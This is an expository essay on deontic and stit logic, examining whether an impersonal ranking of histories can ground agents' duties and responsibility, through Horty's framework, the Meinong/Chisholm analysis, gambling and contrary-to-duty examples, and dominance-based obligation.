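# Can an impersonal ranking of outcomes ground an agent's duties and responsibility?

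## Histories, choices and two kinds of "ought"

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "ought" can express a judgement about how things should turn out or about what somebody must do. "Albert ought to win the medal" can be read either way. It may mean that a win would be fitting, because Albert has trained very hard and deserves it. It may also mean that Albert ought to win the medal for his team and had better train for it. *Session 10* (2019), a Ruhr University Bochum course text on the logic of action, calls the first reading "situational" and the second "agent-implicating".

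One can accept the situational reading without holding anyone to an obligation. Whether Albert wins may depend on his rivals, the judges and his luck, and the sentence does not identify anyone who has to act. On the agent-implicating reading, Albert can fail to do what he ought to do, and his team can then reproach him.

The difference matters to consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are. They start by ranking possible futures from worse to better, without reference to any agent. They need further premises to conclude "you must do this" or "this was your fault". Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, formalized the problem by combining deontic logic with stit ("seeing to it that") logic, a formal theory of agency that Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and other philosophers developed in the late twentieth century.

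### Moments, histories and options

Stit logic represents time as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree with a single past and, usually, several possible futures. Because the past doesn't branch, if two moments both come before a third, one of the two comes before the other. A history is a maximal path through the tree, one complete possible course of events, and Hₘ is the set of histories that pass through moment m.

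When several histories continue from a moment, a statement about the future has no truth value at the moment alone. "Albert will win" is true along some histories and false along others. Stit logicians therefore evaluate every formula at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history through it. McNamara, reviewing Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, calls this treatment of the open future "still controversial" and points out that Horty adopts the framework without defending it.

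Agents constrain the future by taking options. At each moment each agent has one or more options, and an option is the set of histories that remain open if the agent takes it. An agent's options at m partition Hₘ, so every history through m belongs to exactly one of them. An agent with a single option, which then contains every history in Hₘ, has no real choice at that moment. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) stresses that taking an option need not be deliberate, so somebody who raises an arm without thinking has still taken one. The logician Krister Segerberg complained that treating options as sets of histories leaves it obscure what the agent actually does to select one set, and when (quoted in Bentzen 2009, *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*). The complaint is fair as far as it goes, because the model represents what an act leaves possible but not the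 bodily movement or the intention behind it.

Two conditions govern the options. First, no option an agent takes now can separate two histories that still run together at some later moment. Second, the options must be independent: any combination of options available to different agents at the same moment must be compatible with at least one history, so no agent's choice can remove an option from another agent choosing at that moment. Bentzen describes independence as rather strong and absolutely central to the stit account of agency. Standard game theory also assumes independence, but game theorists usually add that everybody's choices together determine a unique outcome. Stit logicians do not assume this, so chance may also affect the outcome.

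The Ruhr University Bochum course represents Albert's choice as a small tree with one moment and three histories. He can push himself or coast. If he pushes himself, he performs well and may or may not win. If he coasts, he neither performs well nor wins.

| History | Albert's option | Performs well (p) | Wins (w) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | push himself | yes | yes | 8 |
| h₂ | push himself | yes | no | 5 |
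| h₃ | coast | no | no | 2 |

Leave the values aside for a moment. Three operators let us describe the rest of the table:

- □φ, "it is settled that φ", is true at m/h when φ is true on every history through m.
- ◇φ, "it is possible that φ", is true at m/h when φ is true on at least one history through m.
- [α]φ, "agent α sees to it that φ", is true at m/h when φ is true on every history in the option of α that contains h.

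In Albert's tree, he wins only on h₁, and he performs well on that history, so □(w → p) and ◇w are both true. The formula [α]p, where α stands for Albert, is true at m/h₁ and m/h₂ because p is true on both histories in the option of pushing himself. [α]p is false at m/h₃.

[α]w is false everywhere, even on h₁, where Albert pushes himself and wins. He does not see to it that he wins there, because the option he took also left h₂ open, where he pushes himself just as hard and somebody else gets the medal. He can, however, see to it that he loses, since [α]¬w is true at m/h₃. Stit logicians express what an agent is able to do by putting ◇ in front of [α], so in Albert's case ◇[α]p and ◇[α]¬w are true and ◇[α]w is false.

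Suppose that a second agent, Albert's strongest rival Bea, decides at the same moment whether to compete. Albert's option of coasting contains only h₃, and h₃ can belong to only one of Bea's two options, so Albert could settle Bea's decision by coasting. To respect independence, we have to add a fourth history, on which Albert coasts and Bea makes the other choice. Suppose also that Albert wins only if he pushes himself and Bea stays away. Then neither of them alone can see to it that he wins, but together they can.

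McNamara raises a problem for the requirement that an agent guarantee the outcome. He imagines a person who aims a gun at somebody, pulls the trigger and hits. A random gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, but none did. The shooter had no option that guaranteed the hit, so on the stit definition the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit. McNamara thinks this makes it far too easy to escape the charge of having done something, and it is hard to disagree about this case. Anyone who builds an account of responsibility on [α]φ faces the same problem, and must either idealise the tree by leaving out remote chances or look for a weaker relation between agent and outcome.

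The operator also attributes too much to agents. Whatever is settled is true on every history in every option, so by this definition each agent sees to it that two and two make four. A stricter version, the "deliberative" stit, adds the condition that φ is not settled, which means that at least one open history makes φ false. This version better matches how we ordinarily talk about doing things, and it matters when we ask whether an agent could have prevented an outcome. But McNamara points out that it makes agency impossible in a deterministic world, which compatibilists reject because they think people can act freely even if determinism is true. Since each version can be defined in terms of the other, Horty works mostly with the simpler one, and the discussion below does the same.

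### The value of a history

The last column of Albert's table comes from a value function, which assigns a number to each history. The number doesn't depend on which agent is choosing or which moment on the history we consider. Horty leaves open what the numbers measure. Ruhr University Bochum suggests the usual candidates, such as the amounts of happiness and suffering, while McNamara remarks that the account is really consequentialist and only loosely utilitarian. Other goods can count too. Someone who thinks Albert deserves the medal can treat desert as one of the things that make h₁ better than h₂.

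The impersonal ought depends only on the order of the numbers. Replacing 8, 5 and 2 with 100, 1 and 0 would leave exactly the same statements of the form "it ought to be that φ" true. The impersonal ought does not depend on probabilities either, and the table does not give Albert's chance of winning if he pushes himself.

These values don't predict what agents will do. In game theory, a player's utilities represent that player's own preferences. Bentzen instead uses values for moral or legal evaluations, because he wants to describe agents who may do what is morally or legally wrong. He adds that these evaluations can change from one situation to the next. Danish law normally forbids a person to cross at a red light. If she sees a child in the street, with a car still far off and plenty of time to save the child, the legal preference reverses, and she may face up to two years in prison if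 she does nothing and the car hits the child. But we can account for this example without letting the value of a history change over time. A history in which she crosses and saves a child differs from one in which she merely crosses, and a fixed value function can assign them values as far apart as we like.

Bartha (2002) makes a more serious complaint in *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a review that shares its title with Horty's book. Giving each history one number, the same for all agents, assumes a complete ranking of social welfare and assumes that each agent's own welfare ranks the histories in the same way. Bartha thinks that only a utilitarian can justify this. It leaves no room for the cases that trouble theorists of rational choice, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everybody pursues their own good and everybody ends up worse off. In Albert's tree, for example, if 8, 5 and 2 are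 what the histories are worth to Albert, then Bea, who wants the medal herself, will have quite different numbers. Bartha would let the evaluation vary between agents or groups, and would allow a partial ordering, in which two histories may not be equally good even though neither is better than the other.

The objection counts against anyone who presents one person's gains as the value of the world. It has less force against using a single ranking here, because the question is what such a ranking could ground if we had one. Granting the consequentialist a complete, agent-neutral ordering puts the case in its most favourable form. If duties do not follow even from that ordering, disagreement about welfare is not the obstacle.

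### What ought to be

When there are finitely many histories, the impersonal "It ought to be that φ", written Oφ, is true at m/h when φ is true on every best history through m. A history through m is best if no other history through m has a higher value. In Albert's tree, h₁ is the only best history, and Albert wins on it, so Ow is true.

With infinitely many histories there may be no best one. Imagine a donor who can give any whole number of euros, without upper limit, and let the value of each history be the sum given. For every history there is a better one. The short condition then goes wrong in a curious way: since there are no best histories, any formula at all is true on "all" of them, contradictions included. The general condition avoids this by means of a threshold:

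Oφ is true at m/h if and only if there is a history h′ through m such that φ is true at m/h″ for every history h″ through m that is at least as good as h′.

The general condition holds when φ is true in every history from some point in the ranking upwards. It ought to be that the donor gives more than 1,000 euros, because φ is true from the 1,001-euro history upwards. There is no particular sum that the donor ought to give, since for any sum there are higher-ranked histories in which the donor gives more. Where best histories exist, any of them can serve as h′, and the general condition gives the same results as the short one.

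Neither condition refers to an agent. Albert's case shows that Oφ can be true even when an agent cannot guarantee φ. Ow is true because it ought to be that Albert wins, but ◇[α]w is false because nothing he can do guarantees a win.

Several principles follow directly from the truth condition:

- □φ → Oφ. What is settled is true on all the open histories, hence on the best of them, hence it ought to be.
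- Oφ → ◇φ. The best histories are themselves open, so what ought to be is possible.
- (Oφ ∧ Oψ) → O(φ ∧ ψ). If all the best histories make φ true and all of them make ψ true, all of them make both true.
- Oφ → ¬O¬φ. It is never the case both that φ ought to be and that its opposite ought to be.
- O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). If the best histories make φ true, and make ψ true wherever they make φ true, they make ψ true.

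Philosophers often attribute to Kant the principle that "ought" implies "can". The second item on the list is weaker, since it requires only that φ be possible, not that any agent be able to bring φ about. Whether Oφ is true depends on the moment and not on any particular history through it, so OOφ is equivalent to Oφ. The Ruhr University Bochum course includes a proof of this equivalence in an exercise.

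The principles for conjunction and for conflict assume that any two histories are comparable. Under the general condition, Oφ and Oψ each have a threshold, and the higher of the two serves as the threshold for O(φ ∧ ψ). Now suppose, along the lines of Bartha's proposal, that two histories are ranked at the top and neither is at least as good as the other. If φ is true on one and false on the other, the first is a threshold for Oφ and the second is a threshold for O¬φ. Both oughts are then true, but O(φ ∧ ¬φ) is false. A partial ranking of outcomes can therefore produce conflicting oughts by itself, while assigning a single number to each history rules them out.

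The first principle on the list is more troubling. McNamara observes that it is now settled that some children will die of starvation. By □φ → Oφ, it ought to be that they die, and by Oφ → ◇φ, it is false that it ought to be that they all live. Both results sound monstrous. He thinks we can call an outcome ideal even when it is no longer possible, and that a utilitarian can consistently say both that we ought to cause Jones some pain to avoid a greater one and that it ought to be that nobody suffers at all.

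Albert's medal raises the same doubt. If he loses the competition, those who said that he deserved to win will go on saying so, and last year's remark that he should have won was of this kind. Yet Ow is false once his loss is settled. The operator O therefore captures only part of the situational reading. It picks out the best of the futures still open, and we need another notion to express regret about what is no longer possible. This limitation matters little for guiding conduct, because nobody can bring about a future that has already closed. It matters more when we look back, as the next example shows.

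### The visit to the aunt

Anne ought to fly to her aunt, and if she does not fly, she ought to call. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty case, because the second "ought" applies only once Anne has not done something that ought to have been done. Such cases have caused problems for deontic logic, and the Ruhr University Bochum course uses this example from Horty to show how branching time helps. In a version with illustrative numbers, Anne either boards the plane at moment m or stays at home. If she stays at home, she reaches a later moment, m₁, at which she can call or not call.

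| History | What happens | Value | Open at m | Open at m₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Anne flies to her aunt | 8 | yes | no |
| k₂ | Anne stays at home and calls | 4 | yes | yes |
| k₃ | Anne stays at home and does not call | 1 | yes | yes |

At m the best history is k₁, so it ought to be that Anne flies. It also ought to be that she does not call, since on k₁ she has no need to. She cannot yet choose between k₂ and k₃, because both histories pass through m₁.

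At m₁ the plane has left without her. Only k₂ and k₃ remain open, and k₂ is the better of them, so it ought to be that she calls. This does not contradict "it ought to be that she does not call", which was true at m. The values of the histories have not changed, but there are now fewer open histories from which to pick the best. We can use the same numerical values at both moments, whereas if we had only the labels "ideal" and "not ideal", we would have to change k₂'s label from "not ideal" at m to "ideal" at m₁.

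The solution depends on the gap in time between the missed flight and the call. In James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murder, one ought not to murder, but if one does, one ought to do it gently. This puzzle has no such gap, because one kills and does so gently in a single act, so the murder is never settled while its manner is still open. Bentzen suggests that one might set aside all the outcomes without a murder and look for the best act relative to those that remain. This is a conditional ought, which goes beyond Oφ as we have defined it.

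At m₁ it is also settled that Anne has not flown, so □φ → Oφ implies, oddly, that it ought to be that she has not flown. Her aunt, who is waiting at the airport, has a complaint about the earlier moment m, when flying was still open and best. Nothing that ought to be at m₁ supports that complaint. To hold Anne to account, we have to ask what she was able to do at m.

### Why deontic logicians began with what ought to be

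Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951. Bartha recounts that most later systems tried to assimilate what agents ought to do to what ought to be. This was attractive partly because ought-to-be had a clear semantics in terms of possible worlds, on which "it ought to be that p" is true in our world if p is true in all the ideal worlds accessible from it. The truth condition of Oφ adapts this idea by replacing the ideal worlds with the best open histories, and it yields all the principles of standard deontic logic.

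Defining what agents ought to do in terms of what ought to be also seemed to lose nothing. In Bartha's example, Arthur ought to visit his mother, and this seems to mean the same as saying that it ought to be that he visits her. If the two statements are equivalent, we need no separate logic of duties. We can apply the operator for what ought to be to sentences about what people do, and read off their obligations. In stit notation, "α ought to see to it that φ" would become O[α]φ.

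Peter Geach objected that such work had little to offer anyone reasoning about the obligations of actual agents. Horty sides with him, and sets out to state precisely the assumption that what an agent ought to do is what it ought to be that the agent does, and to show that it is mistaken. In Bartha's terms, statements of what ought to be are evaluative and statements of what agents ought to do are prescriptive, and deontic reasoning is characteristically about the prescriptive ones.

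### Responsibility before and after the fact

We may say that winning is Albert's responsibility, meaning that he has something to do. We may also ask who is responsible for Anne's aunt having waited in vain, which uses the word in a different sense. Ramírez Abarca calls the first sense forward-looking responsibility, which an agent has when others expect the agent to comply with a duty to bring something about. A student who has to hand in an essay by a certain date has this kind of responsibility. The second sense is backward-looking responsibility, which concerns a state of affairs that has already come about. A judge in a murder trial is looking for this kind when she wants to establish who did the killing.

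Ramírez Abarca defines backward-looking responsibility as a relation between an agent and a state of affairs. The agent is responsible if their degree of involvement in bringing it about warrants blame or praise under some system of norms. He treats a failed obligation as a precondition of blame and a fulfilled one as a precondition of praise. Neither is enough by itself, because blame and praise also depend on what the agent knew, believed and intended. A person who acted in ignorance or under compulsion may have an excuse.

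On this account the two kinds of responsibility follow one another in time. Before the deadline the student has a duty. If the deadline passes and no essay has arrived, we cite the missed duty as one reason for blaming the student. Bentzen places these judgements in the tree according to when we can make them. We settle what an agent ought to do before the agent has chosen, so the answer is the same on every history through the moment. Once the agent has taken an option, we can say what the agent is seeing to, and the answer is the same on all the histories in that option. We generally can't judge responsibility until the outcome has occurred, and the verdict may differ between two histories in the same option. Someone who tries to do something and fails is responsible for the attempt, but not for having done it.

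Oφ belongs at the earliest of these stages, and even there it is not a duty, because it names no agent. The agent-implicating reading requires an agentive ought, written ⊙αφ for "agent α ought to see to it that φ", whose truth depends in some way on α's options. Even naming an agent in the formula may not be enough. Humberstone (1991), in *Two kinds of agent-relativity*, distinguishes an ought that depends on a particular agent's circumstances from an ought whose onus falls on that agent. And an agent who has failed in a duty is not thereby responsible for everything that went badly afterwards. So what, besides Oφ, must be true before a particular agent has a duty to see to it that φ? And what, besides the failure of that duty, must be true before the agent is responsible for the outcome?

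## Why "it ought to be that the agent does it" is not yet a duty

The simplest way to get from the impersonal ought to a duty is to put the agent's action inside the ought, so that ⊙αφ becomes O[α]φ. Logicians call this the Meinong/Chisholm analysis. Alexius Meinong introduced the idea in 1894 and Roderick Chisholm took it up in the 1960s, although Chisholm credited Nicolai Hartmann, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*.

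With finitely many histories, "α ought to see to it that φ" is then true at a moment if α sees to it that φ on every best history still open. Jacob Ross notes in *Personal and impersonal obligation* that many philosophers have held a view of this kind, and he argues that it is false.

### What the analysis has going for it

Part of the appeal is economy. Logicians have compared obligation and permission with necessity and possibility for many centuries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* recalls, and O fits that tradition, since it works like a necessity operator that looks only at the best histories. The analysis adds nothing to it except [α], which we need anyway to talk about action. Several plausible principles about duties then follow from the truth conditions:

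- O[α]φ → ◇[α]φ. If α ought to see to it that φ, then α is able to. For Oφ we could derive only that φ is possible.
- O[α]φ → Oφ. Whatever an agent sees to is true, so if the agent sees to φ on all the best histories, φ is true on all of them.
- (O[α]φ ∧ O[α]ψ) → O[α](φ ∧ ψ). An option that guarantees φ and guarantees ψ guarantees both.
- O[α]φ → ¬O[α]¬φ. No option guarantees both φ and its opposite, so an agent never has contradictory duties.

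With two operators, we can also put a negation in two places. O[α]¬φ means that α ought to prevent φ, while O¬[α]φ means only that α ought not to be the one who guarantees it. A doctor who ought not to bring about a patient's death may have no duty to keep the patient alive at all costs. Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl used distinctions like this to develop a theory of "normative positions", which other logicians have applied to legal relations.

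The analysis does produce some empty duties, since every agent sees to whatever is settled. Replacing [α] with the deliberative stit removes these cases.

### The two readings of "ought"

Peter Geach and Gilbert Harman objected that the analysis confuses two readings of "Albert ought to win the medal", which can mean that Albert deserves to win or that he has a duty to win. If a logic translates duties into statements about what ought to be, it seems likely to turn what Albert deserves into something he must do.

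This does not happen in stit models. In Albert's tree, the situational reading, Ow, is true, but the agent-implicating reading, O[α]w, is false because [α]w is false on every history. On h₁, the only best history, Albert does see to it that he performs well, so O[α]p is true. Ruhr University Bochum answers the objection with the same three results.

The analysis can also give different results for different agents. Suppose that a letter ought to go out today and that only Anne has it. On every best history she posts it, and posting it guarantees that it goes out, so O[Anne](the letter goes out) is true. Her colleague Ben cannot make her post it because, by independence, each of his options leaves open a history on which the letter stays on her desk. So O[Ben](the letter goes out) is false.

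This answer implies that some things people say are false. Albert's coach may well tell him that he ought to win for the team, and mean it as a demand on him. On this analysis the coach is wrong, and the nearest true statement is that Albert ought to perform well. That seems acceptable, since Albert can't do more than that. So the objection fails as a complaint about ambiguity.

### The gambling problem

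Horty's own objection is about which action the analysis selects. In Bartha's version, from his review *Agency and Deontic Logic*, someone with $5 can either bet it, double or nothing, on a coin toss she cannot control, or keep it.

| History | What happens | Value, first case | Value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | She gambles and wins | 10 | 10 |
| g₂ | She gambles and loses | 0 | 0 |
| g₃ | She declines | 5 | 10 |

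In the first case, g₁ is the only best history. It belongs to the option {g₁, g₂}, and she gambles in both of these histories, so [α](gamble) is true at m/g₁. Hence O[α](gamble) is true, and on the Meinong/Chisholm analysis she ought to gamble. Most of us would say she has no such duty. She may gamble if she likes, but nobody could reproach her for keeping her $5.

The odds make no difference to whether O[α](gamble) is true. With a fair coin, the two options have the same average payoff. If she wins only once in a thousand tosses, gambling is worth one cent on average, but O[α](gamble) is still true. Bartha calls this indifference to probability "doubly strange". The size of the loss doesn't matter either. In Ruhr University Bochum's version, the loser ends up at −20 and the duty to gamble remains.

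The deliberative stit doesn't help either. It adds only the condition that an agent can't see to what is already settled, and whether she gambles is not settled, so the duty to gamble stays. The change removes only an odd side effect of the simpler operator. She can't guarantee a win, so it is settled that she does not see to it that she wins. With the simpler operator, it follows that she ought to see to it that she does not see to it that she wins.

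Now suppose the value of declining rises to 10, as in the last column. Declining guarantees 10, while gambling yields 10 at best and possibly nothing, so it seems she ought to decline. But g₁ and g₃ are now both best histories. She gambles on g₁, so [α](decline) is false there, which makes O[α](decline) false. O[α](gamble) is also false, because she declines on g₃. The analysis therefore misses her duty to decline, having earlier implied a duty to gamble that she does not have.

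The two cases are points on a scale. If declining is worth less than 10, even 9.99, she ought to gamble. If it is worth exactly 10, she has no duty either way. She has a duty to decline only if declining is worth more than 10.

Bartha points out a weakness in the example. Winning $10 is the best outcome for the gambler, but the bookmaker loses what she wins. If the bookmaker also starts with $5 and we count both people's money equally, the total is $10 on all three histories of the first case. The histories are then equally good, so she no longer has a duty to gamble.

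As a repair, Bartha also suggests an example where everyone gains or loses together. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow or ban research that could bring the world cheap energy but could also cause a nuclear disaster. Cheap energy has value 10, disaster 0 and a ban 5. The structure is the same as before, and it follows that the government ought to allow the research, however likely the disaster is. If the world could safely get equally cheap energy under a ban, the ban would be worth 10, but the government would still have no duty to impose it.

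### Judging an option by its best history

Both wrong verdicts come from the way the two truth conditions combine. With finitely many histories, O[α]φ is true exactly when [α]φ holds at every best history, and [α]φ holds at a history exactly when the option containing that history guarantees φ. So O[α]φ is true exactly when every option that contains a best history guarantees φ.

The score of an option K, written max(K), is the highest value of any history in K. An option contains a best history exactly when no other option has a higher score. Therefore O[α]φ is true exactly when every option with the highest score guarantees φ.

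Decision theorists call this way of scoring options "maximax", because it maximises the maximum. In the first gambling case, gambling scores 10 and declining scores 5, so only gambling counts. In the second case both score 10, so a duty would have to be something that both options guarantee, and they have nothing relevant in common. Neither calculation uses the value of g₂, which is why we could lower it as far as we liked.

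The result is similar with infinitely many histories. Suppose a gamble has no upper limit on its prizes and the safe alternative is worth 5. Every history with a value above 5 then belongs to the gamble, so by the general condition for O the agent ought to take the gamble, even if nearly all of its outcomes are terrible.

The brackets in O[α]φ bring the agent's limited control into the evaluation too late. We first pick out the best histories, as if somebody could choose among them directly, and only then ask what the options containing them guarantee. But the agent has to choose a whole option, with its bad histories as well as its good ones.

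This also explains why the analysis often seems right. If all the histories in an option have the same value, its best history is as good a guide as any other, and maximax picks the option that anybody would pick. The analysis also works for Albert, because the worst result of pushing himself (5) is better than coasting (2). But if he risked a serious injury, so that h₂ was worth −50, O[α](push himself) would still be true. A defender could restrict the analysis to agents who fully control the value of what happens, but in a world with chance and other people, very few agents have that control.

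### When the uncertainty comes from another person

The same problem arises without a coin. Suppose Anne's aunt has one spare bed, and Anne and her cousin Ben decide at the same moment whether to visit. The aunt would much prefer Anne, two guests would be a nuisance, and it would be worst if nobody came.

| | Ben goes | Ben stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Anne goes | 4 | 10 |
| Anne stays at home | 8 | 0 |

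In the best history, Anne goes and Ben stays at home, so O[Ben](Ben stays at home) is true. Suppose Anne has told Ben that she can't be bothered to go. She could still go, so the best history is still open and, on the analysis, Ben still ought to stay at home. If he does, and Anne doesn't go, the aunt spends the day alone.

Most people would say that Anne ought to go and that Ben, since she won't, ought to go in her place. On the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, these duties imply that it ought to be that Anne goes and that it ought to be that Ben goes. By the principle for conjunction, it then ought to be that both go, but that history is worth only 4. In *The irreducibility of personal obligation* (2010), Ross argues against the analysis with cases of this general kind, which are multi-agent versions of the familiar contrary-to-duty puzzles.

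A reviewer of *The irreducibility of personal obligation* objects that Ross takes the logical principles for granted, and that if the analysis is plausible to begin with, perhaps we should give up the principle for conjunction instead. This is a fair objection to Ross's informal argument, but it doesn't help anyone who starts with a value function, because the principle then follows from the truth condition for O. To avoid the principle, a defender of the analysis would have to change that condition or give up the complete ranking.

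The reviewer also asks, with more reason, whether the language of the examples is too poor to express them. We could add a conditional ought and look only at the histories on which Anne stays at home. The best of these is the one on which Ben goes, so, given that Anne stays, he ought to go. But we have to decide what to hold fixed. We hold Anne's choice fixed when we ask about Ben's duty, and Ben's choice fixed when we ask about Anne's. The conditional ought gives sensible answers here because we have already taken account of who is choosing.

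### Giving values to prospects

A defender can also argue that the problem lies in the values assigned to histories. The gambler chooses between prospects, where a prospect is all the histories that an option leaves open, together with their probabilities. We could calculate each option's expected value, the probability-weighted average of its histories' values, and assign that number to every history in the option.

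With a fair coin, gambling has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so g₁ and g₂ are both worth 5. In the first case g₃ is also worth 5, so all three histories tie and she has no duty to gamble or to decline. In the second case g₃ is worth 10 and the other two are still worth 5, so O[α](decline) is true. Both verdicts are now right, with no change to the definitions of O and [α].

But the impersonal ought has changed its meaning. If g₁ and g₂ have the same value, it is no longer true that it ought to be that she wins. Nor is it true that it ought to be that Albert wins the medal, because winning and losing after the same effort now count as equally good. The values also depend on the moment. Once the coin has landed on the winning side, there is nothing left to average, and g₁ is worth 10 again. The treatment of Anne's missed flight, however, relied on values that stay fixed while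 histories drop out.

With two agents, a history may not even have a single value. Suppose Anne and Ben are each as likely as not to visit the aunt. Going then has an expected value of (4 + 10)/2 = 7 for Anne, and staying at home has an expected value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5 for Ben. The history on which Anne goes and Ben stays belongs to both options, so it would have to be worth 7 for Anne and 5 for Ben. The defender could restore a single value for each history by averaging only over chance events, not people's choices, but then Ben would again have a duty to stay at home.

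Finally, the ranking of histories does not supply the probabilities, and its order alone is no longer enough. In the first case, changing the value of a win from 10 to 100 does not change the order, but it raises the expected value of gambling from 5 to 50, which turns a tie into a duty to gamble. We also need to say whose probabilities count. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) defines an ought for agents in terms of their beliefs, partly to say when a failure is excusable. A gambler may well need this kind of ought, but her duty then depends on her beliefs as well as on the value of the outcomes.

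### Keeping the two parts and changing the ought

Some logicians still analyze a duty as an ought plus an action, but replace the impersonal ought with a personal one. In *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency*, McNamara starts from statements of the form "α is obliged to be such that p". Such an obligation already belongs to α, although p need not describe anything α does. He then adds agency with a separate operator.

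This is an improvement if the worry is that O doesn't specify whose duty it is, but it does not by itself solve the gambling problem. Suppose we interpret the personal ought by assigning each agent a set of histories acceptable for that agent. The derivation above still applies with "acceptable for α" in place of "best". If the gambler's only acceptable history is the one on which she wins, she ought to gamble. To avoid this, we would have to accept or reject each of her options as a whole.

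Another approach defines Oφ as □(d → φ), where d means roughly that all the relevant demands have been met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Alan Anderson and Kanger, and notes that Belnap and his colleagues combined an ought of this sort with stit. If d is true on g₃ and false on both gambling histories, then O[α](decline) is true, as it should be in the second case. But the value function does not determine where d is true. To make d false on the gambling histories, somebody must first decide that gambling fails to meet the demands on her, which is the question at issue.

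### Accepting the verdict as a judgement about the world

The remaining reply is to accept O[α](gamble) but deny that it is advice. The formula is true because she gambles, and wins, in the best history still open. In Bartha's terms, it is evaluative rather than prescriptive. The second case causes no trouble either, because one of its two best histories contains a gamble, so it would be wrong to say that things can turn out for the best only if she declines.

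This seems right as a defence of O, but it concedes the main point against the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, which was supposed to tell us what agents ought to do. A gambler who accepts that it ought to be that she gambles can still sensibly ask whether to gamble, and we would need something else to answer her.

O[α](gamble) can't be defended as a duty in light of how things will actually turn out, which the gambler can't be expected to know. In a branching tree, there is no fact yet about how a future toss will turn out, unlike a coin that has already landed under a cup. The analysis also makes O[α](gamble) true at m/g₂, where she gambles and loses everything, as well as at m/g₁, so the reason she ought to gamble can't be that it turns out well.

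The reply also affects blame. If O[α](gamble) is a real obligation, someone who cautiously keeps her $5 has violated it and so meets Ramírez Abarca's precondition for blame. In the second case, someone who gambles away a certain 10 does not meet that precondition, because she had no duty to decline. A defender can avoid both results by treating these formulas as judgements about the world, but then they give no obligations that anyone could violate.

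## Duties from ranking an agent's options

In his own account of duties, Horty uses the unchanged value function to rank each agent's options, since an agent has to choose a whole option. He holds that an agent ought to see to whatever all the top-ranked options guarantee.

Horty set out this account in 1996, in *Agency and obligation*. He took the idea of dominance from decision theory's treatment of choice under uncertainty, where the chooser has no probabilities to work with. According to McNamara, Horty does without probabilities because he thinks they are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when the outcome depends on what other people choose.

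### Comparing options state by state

Options are sets of histories, so ranking them requires comparing sets. Let X and Y be sets of histories through the same moment. Y is at least as good as X, written X ≤ Y, if every history in Y has a value at least as high as every history in X.

This test already handles the gamble. Gambling leaves 10 and 0 open and declining gives 5, so neither option is at least as good as the other. If declining is worth 10, it is at least as good as gambling, and the reverse is false. But the test is too strict when other people are choosing too, as Ramírez Abarca shows with a game for two players. Nikolai and Dolokhov each put a coin on the table, heads up or tails up, and neither can influence the other. The house then pays them a sum in roubles:

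| | Dolokhov plays heads | Dolokhov plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai plays heads | 10 | 5 |
| Nikolai plays tails | 9 | 4 |

Nikolai gets either 10 or 5 roubles if he plays heads, and either 9 or 4 if he plays tails, depending on what Dolokhov does. Heads is not at least as good as tails, because the worse outcome of heads, 5, is less than the better outcome of tails, 9. Yet Nikolai has an excellent reason to play heads, since it gets him one rouble more whatever Dolokhov does. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, and the statistician Leonard Savage made it explicit in the early 1950s.

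To capture it, Horty divides the histories into states. Pick one option for every agent other than α, and keep only the histories that all these options have in common. The resulting set is a state for α. Nikolai has two states, one for each of Dolokhov's options. If K and K′ are options of α:

- K ⪯ K′ if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S in every state S.
- K′ dominates K, written K ≺ K′, if K ⪯ K′ is true and K′ ⪯ K is false.
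- K is optimal if no option of α dominates it.

With finitely many options, ⊙αφ is true at m/h when every optimal option of α at m guarantees φ. Heads dominates tails, so heads is Nikolai's only optimal option and he ought to play it. Under this definition, Albert also has a duty to push himself.

If there are infinitely many options, there may be no optimal one, as with the donor who can always give a euro more. The general condition works like the threshold for O:

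⊙αφ is true at m/h if and only if, for every option K of α that does not guarantee φ, some option K′ dominates K and guarantees φ, and every option K″ with K′ ⪯ K″ also guarantees φ.

In the donor's case, ⊙ and O then give the same results.

### Why the states must not depend on the choice

Sure-thing reasoning goes wrong if the choice affects which state comes about. Ruhr University Bochum takes an example from Horty, in which a student can study or slack before an exam:

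| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 4 | 0 |
| Slacks | 6 | 2 |

If we treat passing and failing as states, slacking is better by 2 whether the student passes or fails, so the student ought to slack. But studying makes passing more likely. If the student passes 80% of the time after studying and 10% after slacking, studying is worth 3.2 on average and slacking 2.4.

Horty's definition blocks the bad argument because passing and failing are not choices made by other agents, so they don't count as states. All the student's histories belong to a single state, in which studying can lead to a value of 4 or 0 and slacking to 6 or 2. Neither option dominates, so the definition gives the student no duty either way, which avoids the wrong verdict but is still not the right one.

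When states do come from other agents, the independence condition on simultaneous choices ensures that every state is compatible with every option. Ramírez Abarca stresses that this is causal independence, meaning that the agent's choice has no effect on which state obtains. The state may still be good evidence about the choice, or the choice about the state, as in Newcomb's problem. A player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains €1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put €1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Players who take only the closed box average €900,000, and players who take both average €101,000. But the choice doesn't change what is in the closed box, so whatever it contains, taking both boxes yields €1,000 more than taking it alone. Horty's definition therefore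 implies that the player ought to take both. Decision theorists have argued about the problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and those who would take only the closed box have a reason to reject dominance as a basis for duties.

The definition has an odder consequence, whatever one's view of Newcomb. If Dolokhov is replaced by a machine that places the second coin at random, Nikolai faces no other agent, so there is only one state, and heads no longer dominates tails. He then has no duty to play heads, although heads still brings in a rouble more whichever way the machine places its coin.

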